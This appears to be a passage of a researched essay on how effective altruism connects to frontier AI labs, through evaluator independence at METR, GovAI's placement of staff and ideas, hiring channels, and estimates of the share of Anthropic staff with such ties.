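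People who have worked inside a lab are well placed to judge such evidence. But they also have former colleagues there and may want to return, which could make them less critical of the company than an outsider with the same knowledge.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The objection about authority would apply equally to an evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic.

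Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the problem lies in the whole network of donors, companies and evaluators, whatever the individuals' motives. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies, and those groups employed former oil staff. Christiano's position in 2023 fits this argument, because he became one of Anthropic's first trustees while the evaluation team that later became METR was still part of his organisation.

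The claims about METR's funding are less well supported. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleges that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through Moskovitz's foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported this without verifying it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive denied that his organisation had received them. METR's public list of supporters is incomplete. It includes neither body, but does include funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism.

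METR has several published safeguards:

- It accepts no money from AI companies, though METR acknowledges that they give it a significant amount of free model use.
- It refuses donations from frontier lab employees. Barnes had earlier described a looser rule, under which METR could take their money if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.
- It tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. Its policy asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.
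- It sorts private information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

The rules on donations are the strongest of these, because METR can refuse money but can't undo existing friendships. The confidentiality levels make leaks across a shared office less likely, but they don't stop someone from going easy on a friend. METR also decides for itself what a reasonable outsider would think.

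The checklist in AEF-1, a standard METR contributed to, covers whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company under review or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. Cunningham worked on a METR report in May 2026 that covered OpenAI, his recent employer, and the checklist did not mention his old job. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

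During METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's share sale in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR reported the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but readers cannot tell whether the talks affected the evaluator's judgement.

METR could borrow a rule that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Under this rule, an evaluator in job talks with a company could explain the technical evidence while someone else decided what to conclude from it. The rule would be harder to apply to friendships, because excluding evaluators with friends at a company might leave METR with too few qualified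 people to reach a conclusion.

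## How did governance institutes supply lab policy teams?

In the early years, some of the labs' most senior policy researchers came from a few institutes. Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, went to DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who helped him lead it, went to OpenAI. GovAI now trains dozens of people a year, but most of the employers it lists for them are governments and other institutes. Effective altruist funders have paid for much of GovAI's work, so anyone who moved from its staff to a lab has worked at an EA-funded organisation, whatever they think of the movement.

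### A small field

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI. In 2018, labs had few places to find researchers who studied the governance of very advanced AI. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, recalls in the centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it started from the speculative premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. The most impressive systems of the time played Go and Atari games and had little practical use. It would have been risky for a young political scientist to build a career on that premise in an ordinary university department.

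At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, governance researchers worked alongside technical staff who met their DeepMind counterparts every week. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) dates its mission to 2016 and its founding as a centre within FHI to 2018.

One of the group's best-known ideas was the "windfall clause", which GovAI's *Annual Report 2019* describes. An AI developer would promise to give away a substantial part of its profits if it ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy. A company can easily make that promise while such profits are a remote prospect, but would find it much harder once it had the money.

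The proposal had six authors, and three of them joined companies it was aimed at. Dafoe went to DeepMind, while Leung and Cullen O'Keefe went to OpenAI. Peter Cihon was at the software company GitHub by the time of GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*. Carrick Flynn was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Garfinkel stayed at GovAI.

Open Philanthropy has also funded CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, but no researcher is confirmed to have moved from CSET to a lab's policy team. American officials are the natural audience for its work, so it may have supplied more staff to the government than to the companies. Its interim executive director, Helen Toner, sits on GovAI's board.

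GovAI itself has depended on effective altruism for funding and legal status. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder up to 2024 and was then about to cover most of its costs for another two years, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). Open Philanthropy also made a separate grant of $19,200 for a single research assistant. Until 2024 GovAI was not a separate legal entity and operated under Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. GovAI's spending roughly tripled from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025.

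### Dafoe and Leung

Dafoe studied war before he worked on AI. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where he researched the causes of peace between liberal states and how reputation and honour motivate fighting, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. His dissertation was about deterring terrorists. Much of this work applies to AI, because rival labs, like rival states, may take risks that neither wants for fear of falling behind.

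In 2021 DeepMind recruited GovAI's director to a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI told the effective altruism community that his opportunity at DeepMind had prompted the centre to become independent of the university.

Dafoe kept his links with GovAI while he worked at DeepMind. *Allan Dafoe*, a profile from IGCC, a University of California institute for research on conflict, describes him as GovAI's founder and president while he was DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. GovAI gave labs independent advice, but for about three years its own advisory board included Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, an employee of its main funder, Open Philanthropy. A formal board replaced the advisory board in 2024.

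He is now Google DeepMind's senior director of frontier strategy and governance. His only confirmed tie to effective altruism is his past work at an EA-funded organisation. He had already been a professor at Yale, so he hardly needed FHI to vouch for his ability, but without FHI he might still be studying war.

Leung helped to found and lead GovAI, then worked at OpenAI, and now works for the UK government as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI's *Team*. The dates of her time at OpenAI and her exact role there are unconfirmed.

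O'Keefe has also left OpenAI to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. If he worked at GovAI before joining OpenAI, he is another of OpenAI's early policy staff with a tie to effective altruism.

Anthropic hired people with organisational experience from GovAI. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up GovAI as an independent centre, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Emma Bluemke, who had expanded GovAI's fellowship from a group of four, later joined Anthropic to build new programmes. They were two of the three core staff whose departures GovAI reported for 2023 and early 2024. The third, Lennart Heim, went to the think tank RAND.

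### Where the fellows went

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship. Each fellow works on a research project with a supervisor, attends seminars and meets people in the field. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* adds that staff will talk to fellows about what job to take next. GovAI also runs a smaller, year-long scheme for Research Scholars.

The table shows the size of the fellowship and the employers GovAI chose to mention in its report for 2023, its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and its report for 2025. The first row may include employers of earlier fellows.

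| Year | Applicants | Fellows | Governments | Institutes | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | UK science department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | UK AI Security Institute | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, SafeAI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |

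Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows instead of 81. The table leaves out the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that some fellows also joined.

If each mention stands for one person, the lists include five fellows at labs, five in governments and eight at institutes. These are minimums, since several fellows could have gone to the same employer. The lists probably overstate the share of fellows who go to labs, because GovAI chose which employers to name and a funder would be more impressed by Google DeepMind than by an obscure charity.

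GovAI's one overall figure is that about 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Sixty per cent of the 36 fellows from 2024 would be about 22 people. If a quarter of them had joined labs (an invented share), that year's fellowship would have supplied five or six policy staff across all the labs. GovAI has now built a database of its alumni's careers, so it could count the actual number.

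Its list of affiliates, a mixture of former staff and outside collaborators, also supports this. In November 2026 the list had 26 people, including two adjunct fellows. Four of them, Dafoe, Joslyn Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask, worked at Google DeepMind, and nobody on the list worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier lab. Most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

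According to GovAI, the average respondent to a survey of alumni thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent. The first estimate is easier to believe. I would not put much weight on the second, because respondents had to compare two futures they can't see.

It fits Heim's case: he arrived as a fellow with little experience and within two years was advising policymakers on computing power. But GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2025, so it could fill the programme with people who would have done well anyway.

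### From papers to company rules

The institutes also supplied ideas. The easiest to trace are about the labs' safety frameworks, in which a company states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, and what it will do if a model acquires them.

In 2023 GovAI researchers surveyed experts from labs, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what companies building very advanced AI should do, and found strong agreement on many of them. Bluemke, one of the seven authors, later joined Anthropic. Her job there was to build programmes, and nothing connects her with the company's framework.

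The same year, *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that companies' own rules were only a first step, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, people can misuse it after release, and copies can spread. The paper proposed safety standards that governments would enforce, possibly by licensing developers. Its 24 authors included Miles Brundage, Leung and O'Keefe, who had all gone from the Oxford circle to OpenAI, and Barnhart, now at Google DeepMind. People with ties to both institutes and labs wrote the proposals together, so the ideas did not have to pass from one to the other. That probably made the proposals more practical, but it also gave people from the industry a say in how governments should regulate it.

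At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. GovAI commented on drafts from some of them, published a rubric for grading the finished frameworks, and held a conference about them with the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI doesn't name the companies it advised or say what they changed. The experts' agreement in 2023 also makes its influence harder to judge, because if nearly everyone already favoured a practice, the labs might have adopted it without GovAI's help.

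The institute's contribution is more distinctive in working out what a test result means. For example, Luca Righetti's 2025 risk model for GovAI can be used to estimate the danger when a lab finds that its AI helps science graduates to make viruses. If AI raised the share of such graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. GovAI estimates that this would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on how severe an epidemic is assumed to be. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the model reached similar central estimates but were very uncertain about them. A lab's policy team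 still has to choose a threshold, and few people have practice at this kind of estimate.

GovAI's researchers have also criticised the companies, objecting to rules that let a lab weaken its protections because a competitor has released a similar model. Still, GovAI's founder is now head of governance at Google DeepMind, whose framework the institute grades.

### Does the route still matter?

Among the current leads of policy or governance work at the three labs, only Dafoe has a confirmed background in a governance institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic is a former journalist. The backgrounds of the current heads of public policy at OpenAI and Anthropic are unconfirmed, and there is no published count of how many of their staff came from government, law or lobbying.

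That share has probably grown, because the work has changed. In 2019 much of Clark's job was explaining AI to policymakers. Labs now face legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union, and need people who can read statutes, answer regulators and argue over new bills. Lawyers and former officials have done this work in other industries for decades. A fellowship in AI governance is a poor substitute for their experience, although it may help them learn the subject.

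GovAI is adapting to the same change. More of its applicants are midway or further through careers in neighbouring fields. It opened a fellowship in Washington in 2025. It also planned a part-time course for congressional and executive staff, and it lends researchers to the British government and the OECD. In 2026 it added a track for people with experience in areas such as communications, fundraising and operations.

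These exchanges make it harder to sort policy staff by background. A researcher might spend a year at GovAI and two years in a British ministry before joining a lab, which would record a hire from government. A count of last employers would therefore miss the institute's influence. An official with 20 years' service might take a three-month fellowship on the way to the same lab, and a count that included every tie to effective altruism would exaggerate the fellowship's influence.

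## How do personal contacts turn into job offers?

Anyone can apply to a frontier lab through its website, but contacts in the effective altruism community help people notice a suitable vacancy, decide the job is worth doing, and find someone whose opinion the hiring manager trusts. The clearest known case is Cullen O'Keefe, whose route to OpenAI began with an introduction from a careers adviser. Evidence for the other channels is weaker because published placement counts cover all kinds of employers, and it is unclear how many of the jobs were at labs.

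### Two routes to OpenAI's policy team

In 2017 O'Keefe was already interested in effective altruism and planned either to earn to give as a corporate lawyer or to work on environmental or prison law. Peter McIntyre, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, suggested AI policy and introduced O'Keefe to several people in the field. This led to an internship and then a job offer from GovAI. By the end of 2018 O'Keefe was working there part time and intended to join OpenAI after law school. In its review of that year, 80,000 Hours reported that both it and O'Keefe thought O'Keefe would have been quite unlikely to take this path without its help.

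Michael Page's route was less direct. He was a lawyer earning to give until an 80,000 Hours article about talent shortages persuaded him to stop. He became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism and then an adviser on policy and ethics at OpenAI. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move into this kind of work forward by two years. It is unclear how he heard about the OpenAI job.

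O'Keefe and Page had both worked at organisations that belonged to the effective altruism movement or took its funding. Counting them, at least four of the five known members of OpenAI's early policy team had a tie to the movement, rather than the two confirmed earlier.

Both cases are unusual successes. 80,000 Hours had recorded more than 2,100 career changes by then and put only 21 in its top two categories. It also discounts such cases, sometimes by 80 per cent or more, because the person might have made the same move anyway.

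### What each channel tells an employer

| Channel | Who hears about the vacancy | What the employer learns beyond the application |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Global | Attendees who meet lab staff | A first impression |
| Job boards | Anyone who looks | Almost nothing |
| Headhunting | People the employer decides to contact | Why a headhunter thinks they fit |
| EA Forum and Alignment Forum | Readers of the hiring post | How the candidate reasons, if they also post there |
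| Shared offices and houses | Friends and colleagues, perhaps before there is an advertisement | What the person is like to be around |
| Referral | Anyone a current employee thinks of | A colleague's opinion of their work |

Transformer reported that three Anthropic recruiters registered for a San Francisco conference in early 2026, so the company evidently thinks the conferences are worth attending. But there are no published figures for how many people the labs have hired after meeting them at one.

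80,000 Hours keeps better records for its job board. By 2018 the board had led to at least one placement at DeepMind. In 2024 it published 5,498 vacancies, which received 961,519 clicks, and 80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through it that year. That is one known placement for about every 6,800 clicks. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, or one for about every 2,300 clicks. It also counts volunteer projects and grants as placements, so some of the 142 didn't get a job.

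80,000 Hours later asked 91 organisations how useful they found its job board, and learned of about 181 more placements. Forty-five of the organisations gave usable answers about applicant quality, and about a fifth of their top candidates had come from the board, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. Employers who like the board were probably more willing to answer. The number of placements at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic is unconfirmed.

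In 2026, effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised an OpenAI job researching the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It has also advertised jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But most of its listings come from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, Probably Good, so it mainly helps more people see vacancies that those organisations already list.

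Holden Karnofsky also used the 80,000 Hours board when he recommended jobs on his blog, Cold Takes, about a year before he joined Anthropic. For *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, he looked for AI-focused organisations with at least ten vacancies on the board. He added METR because he advised it and knew it well, and disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Someone who saw a job on both boards and then read his post might think that three sources had independently recommended the employer, when all three relied on 80,000 Hours.

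80,000 Hours also suggests candidates directly to employers. It ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements in which its help made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. For 15 of these, it checked that the employer hadn't already been considering the candidate and that the candidate hadn't applied another way. This test is stricter than the one used for the job board, whose figures include people who might have found the same vacancy elsewhere.

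The service has since grown. De Santis reports in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that its database holds more than 16,000 people. An AI system searches the database, and a human headhunter refines the list. The team had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, but roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for the roles it worked on had never been in the database.

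De Santis's advertisement was a hiring post on the EA Forum. Labs can advertise there too, or on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, though there is no count of how many hires come from these posts. Candidates' own writing may matter more, as it did for Paul Christiano, because a hiring manager who reads the forums may find people who haven't applied for a job.

The effect of shared offices and houses is harder to trace. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". People who work at Constellation in Berkeley, or visit DeepMind's London offices as some MATS fellows have, could easily hear that a team is about to expand. But friends often already work in the same field, so a shared house like Dario Amodei and Karnofsky's doesn't show how anyone got a job.

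### Why referrals favour people like the existing staff

People tend to befriend others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. When a manager asks the team whether they know anyone good, they name these friends. Effective altruists on the team will probably suggest other effective altruists more often than a random search would find them, even if neither they nor the manager cares whether a candidate belongs to the movement.

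Employers also have good reasons to use referrals. The person making one may have worked with the candidate for months, and would be embarrassed if the candidate did badly. A trusted colleague's opinion could save a manager from interviewing dozens of strangers.

Newcomers don't necessarily need close friends at a lab. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in the 1970s that acquaintances are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. An outsider may therefore gain more from a conference or a course than someone gains from a shared house where they already know everyone.

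An invented example shows how much referrals could affect a small team. Suppose it starts with four people, three of whom have a tie to effective altruism. Members with a tie refer someone else with one 80 per cent of the time, and members without a tie do so 20 per cent of the time. Let s be the share of the team with a tie. If a random member refers the next hire, the chance that the new person has a tie is

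0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)

For the fifth member, this comes to 65 per cent. Suppose that only 10 per cent of qualified people in the wider job market have a tie to the movement. Once the team has 40 members, the expected share is about 60 per cent if every new hire comes through a referral, 32 per cent if half do, and 17 per cent if none does. The team could therefore keep much closer ties to the movement than the wider job market has, even if no one chose candidates for their views.

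Hiring through referrals would also preserve any other trait the first members share. Several of Anthropic's founders were physicists, so their referrals might have brought in more physicists as well as more effective altruists. The first employees' friendships will matter much less if a lab recruits hundreds of people through open applications, as a fast-growing company usually must.

### Do interviews about the mission select effective altruists?

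Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to an Axios report cited in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, but it is not known whether they got the job.

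Dario Amodei is reportedly worried that the prospect of great wealth will make it harder to keep employees who care about the mission. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, so many people would have reason to apply even if they had never thought about AI risk.

The question seems to select for concern about AI risk, or at least for willingness to lose money over it. A candidate with no interest in effective altruism could give an excellent answer, while an effective altruist who had planned to give their shares to malaria charities might be dismayed by the loss.

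Effective altruists may still have an advantage. They are more likely to have discussed such trade-offs before. Someone who has given away 10 per cent of their salary for years can also point to evidence that money isn't their main motive, which most other candidates can't do.

Candidates can easily rehearse promises, and some spend more than $4,000 on coaching. As an invented example, suppose half of all candidates would really accept the loss, and 90 per cent of them say they would. If 60 per cent of the others say the same, hearing this answer raises the chance that a candidate would accept the loss from 50 to only 60 per cent. To learn much more, an interviewer would need to ask about past behaviour.

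Employers can also favour people from the movement by looking for background knowledge. Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, writes in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that applicants with great credentials are often turned down because many roles need a particular set of skills and "high context (whether in EA or in AI safety)". He was discussing jobs on the board in general. People can acquire that knowledge from papers or a degree, but someone who has spent two years at reading groups and conferences will probably have much of it already.

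### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

Critics had objected to lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours board for some time. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a complaint to 80,000 Hours staff that some of the jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about the companies. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours defended listing jobs outside safety, arguing that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

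The argument became much more heated after several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI that spring. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and had broken its promise of computing power for its superalignment team. Raemon accepted that some people might do good work there, but thought they would need unusual skill and judgement, which a public job board could not select for.

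Barnes replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. The job board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He thought that even if the company was reckless, it was better for the world if nobody stole its models.

Raemon doubted the job titles, and thought there was a 60 per cent chance that one vacancy for an alignment researcher was really for work on making models more capable. Barnes relied more on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goals became less focused on safety. That would let 80,000 Hours catch a misleading description, but someone might have taken the job a year earlier.

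Another commenter asked who could do important safety work at OpenAI but not know it was hiring. The listing would mostly influence people who knew about the job but were hesitating, and seeing it on a board known for high-impact careers could look to them like approval. I think this is the strongest argument against the listings, because a disclaimer doesn't fully answer it. In an informal Twitter poll of 140 people the previous year, 55 per cent had not known that the board included jobs meant only to build skills and credentials, and thought this mattered.

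Defenders of the listings replied that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, so it was better if the people who took them cared about safety. This argument works for safety roles, where a committed researcher may do better work than the next candidate, but it is a poor defence of harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours itself points out that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so taking a harmful job probably makes the harm worse.

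80,000 Hours kept the remaining OpenAI vacancies and rewrote the notes that accompany them. Its list of employers shows 39 vacancies at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, now labelled "AI safety, policy & security roles only". Anthropic had more than 500 openings in August 2026, so 80,000 Hours probably lists fewer than a tenth of them. The effective altruism movement's own job board includes OpenAI safety roles, which suggests that 80,000 Hours still lists some of those too.

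In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). It still carries junior roles in those fields and links to other boards that specialise in them. Experienced readers who are open to any cause will now see mostly AI jobs, so openings at the labs face less competition for their attention.

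## How many frontier lab staff have effective altruism connections?

No known census counts the staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with ties to effective altruism. The most useful figures come from Anthropic, where newspapers have found 50 to 60 current and former employees who signed the Giving What We Can pledge, equal to about 1 per cent of its workforce of more than 5,000. The pledge is only one kind of tie, so the share of staff with any tie is almost certainly higher, perhaps several times higher, and probably higher still on the safety teams.

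### The public counts

In late 2026 the Wall Street Journal analysed the pledge's signatories and found at least 50 from Anthropic. Retellings of its article differ on who they are. Infobae (2026) and Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!*, a Turkish article that gives the same number without naming the Journal, describe them as current and former employees. Madata, which took its account from another Greek site, adds investors and senior executives. Executives are employees, so only the investors would reduce the number of staff.

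The Financial Times found more than 60 current and former employees, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. This makes it more plausible that the Journal reached 50 without counting investors. But both newspapers probably relied on Giving What We Can's public list, and if so, they would have missed the same people.

The only count that compares labs comes from Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the San Francisco conference in early 2026, more than twice the combined total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

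The table lists these figures alongside the counts of named people at the labs. Employment at a lab doesn't count as a connection to effective altruism, even though Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

| Group | Date | Kind of tie | Number with it | Out of | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff (Wall Street Journal) | Late 2026 | Participation (pledge) | At least 50 | More than 5,000 | Includes former staff and perhaps investors; misses other ties |
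| Anthropic staff (Financial Times) | Late 2026 | Participation (pledge) | More than 60 | More than 5,000 | Includes former staff; misses other ties |
| Anthropic staff | Early 2026 | Participation (conference) | Nearly 30 | 2,000 to 3,000 | One event; some went to recruit |
| Staff of four rival labs | Early 2026 | Participation (conference) | At most 14 | Unconfirmed | One event, far from DeepMind's London base |
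| Anthropic's founders | 2021 | Any of the four | At least 4 | 8 | Two pledges may be later; little is known about three founders |
| OpenAI safety staff | 2016–20 | Any of the four | At least 2 | 6 | Only the best-known staff |
| OpenAI policy staff | 2016–20 | Any of the four | At least 4 | 5 | Only the best-known staff |
| Authors of DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* | 2017 | Any of the four | None confirmed, one possible | 8 | Several careers are obscure |

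Other published claims give no numbers, and could be true whether Anthropic had 100 staff with ties to effective altruism or 1,000. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude*, published in The New Indian Express, reports that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to the movement. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, writes that many AI researchers in general have such ties. An EA Forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, claims more specifically that many early and senior Anthropic employees identify as effective altruists or have worked for the movement's organisations.

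Transformer guessed that "dozens, if not hundreds" of Anthropic employees had signed the pledge, besides the three it named. The two newspapers have since confirmed dozens. The total could be in the hundreds only if both newspapers missed most of the signers.

### What share is that?

The percentage depends heavily on which headcount is used. The Information put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,000 in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives more than 800 at the time of a share buyback earlier that year. The next table shows what share of the staff 50 or 60 signers would have been at each date if all of them had worked at Anthropic.

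| Date | Staff | 50 signers | 60 signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 300 | 17% | 20% |
| 2025 share buyback | More than 800 | 6% | 7.5% |
| November 2025 | More than 2,000 | 2.5% | 3% |
| May 2026 | About 3,000 | 1.7% | 2% |
| November 2026 | More than 5,000 | 1% | 1.2% |

The 17 per cent figure is not an estimate for 2023, because some of the signers probably joined later. Counting only named people, five on the staff by the end of that year had a tie that clearly came earlier: Dario Amodei, Ben Mann, Amanda Askell, Evan Hubinger and Anne le Roux. They made up just under 2 per cent of the 300. The true share with any tie was surely higher, and could have been above 17 per cent if many early employees had ties other than a pledge. Nolan's report that many of them came from the movement suggests the share was towards the upper end of this range.

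According to Madata, the Journal described Amodei as typical of Anthropic. That may be fair to the founders, three of whom have signed, but it describes the company as a whole poorly, since about 99 per cent of the staff are not known to have signed.

One per cent is still a very high rate for this pledge. Infobae reports almost 11,500 signatories in 120 countries. Even if all of them lived in the United States, only about one American in 30,000 would have signed, and Anthropic's rate would be roughly 300 times as high. Some of that gap has nothing to do with AI, since Anthropic employs well-paid graduates in a city where the movement is strong. Another software firm in the same city might also have a rate far above the national average.

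### What the counts get wrong

Counting pledge signatures would miss all four of the invented employees introduced at the beginning, and it may miss real ones too. Mann announced that he identified as an effective altruist, but the retellings don't list him among the signers.

The movement's advice may have made this undercount worse. 80,000 Hours came to tell most readers that they could do more good through their work than through donations. Someone who took a safety job for that reason might well see the job as their contribution and see no need to promise 10 per cent of their salary too.

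Pledge counts also include people who no longer have much to do with the movement. The pledge covers a whole working life, so Amodei's 2010 signature still counts, although he says he is not an effective altruist. An early signature also isn't evidence of concern about AI. According to Infobae, signers promised to fight poverty in developing countries until 2014, when Giving What We Can widened the wording to improving the lives of others.

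Former staff inflate the ratio because they appear among the signers but not in the current headcount. Takvim's list of signers, for example, includes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. If ten of the 50 signers have left, the remaining 40 make up 0.8 per cent of the staff. If those ten had already left by December 2023, the hypothetical figure for that month would fall from 17 per cent to 13.

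The thirty people counted at the conference were between 1 and 1.5 per cent of staff, since the headcount at the time was between 2,000 and 3,000. Three of them were recruiters, who may have gone only to find candidates. But many people who have been to such conferences will skip any particular one, especially once they have the job they wanted.

### From signers to everyone with a tie

The pledge figure can give a rough estimate of the total if we know how many people with a tie sign the pledge. Call that fraction c. The number of staff with any tie is then

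50 / c

Nine people from OpenAI's early safety and policy teams and Anthropic's founding group have a confirmed tie to effective altruism, and four of them have signed. If the same share of Anthropic's connected staff have signed, the company would have about 112 connected people, or a little over 2 per cent of its staff.

That figure is probably too low, because reporters have looked closely at these nine and a pledge on a public list is the easiest tie for them to find. Among ordinary employees, c might be one in five, which would give 250 people (5 per cent), or one in ten, which would give 500 (10 per cent). A reasonable guess is that between 2 and 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff have at least one of the four ties. Nobody has measured c, so the true share could fall outside this range.

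Someone with access to both lists of names could improve on the guess by borrowing a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and see how many of the fish have marks. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimate for the whole lake is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The 50 signers could serve as one sample and 30 conference registrants as the other. If ten people were in both samples, the estimate would be 50 × 30 / 10, or 150 people, which is 5 per cent of a staff of 3,000. If three people were in both, the estimate would be 500, or 17 per cent.

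The method assumes that people who sign the pledge are no more likely than others to go to a conference. But keen members tend to do both, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also misses people whose only tie is a past job at an EA-funded nonprofit, because they wouldn't appear on either list. The estimate would have to include only signers who were employed at the time of the conference, and the overlap between the two groups isn't public.

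### What donation matching doesn't show

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their donations of company shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. This figure is not the share of staff who are effective altruists, though the founders' history makes the two easy to confuse.

The programme is attractive to anyone who wants to give money away. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the match at up to three to one. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-assisted reference site, employees could pledge up to half their equity on those terms until 2024, and since 2025 have been able to pledge up to a quarter with a one-to-one match. The charity didn't need any connection with effective altruism, so an early employee who wanted to give $500,000 to their old university could have sent it $2 million.

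Newer staff must also be taking part in large numbers. The company had between 3,000 and 5,000 employees when it reported the figure, so between 1,500 and 2,500 people were in the programme. Even if all 800 or so employees from the time of the 2025 buyback had stayed and taken part, the programme would still have to include at least 700 of the 2,200 people hired since, or 1,700 of 4,200 on the larger headcount. That is at least roughly a third of the newer staff, and most of them would have joined on the less generous terms.

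The programme would also have 30 to 50 participants for every signer the Journal found. Some of the other participants may be effective altruists who never signed, but taking part in the programme is not evidence that they are.

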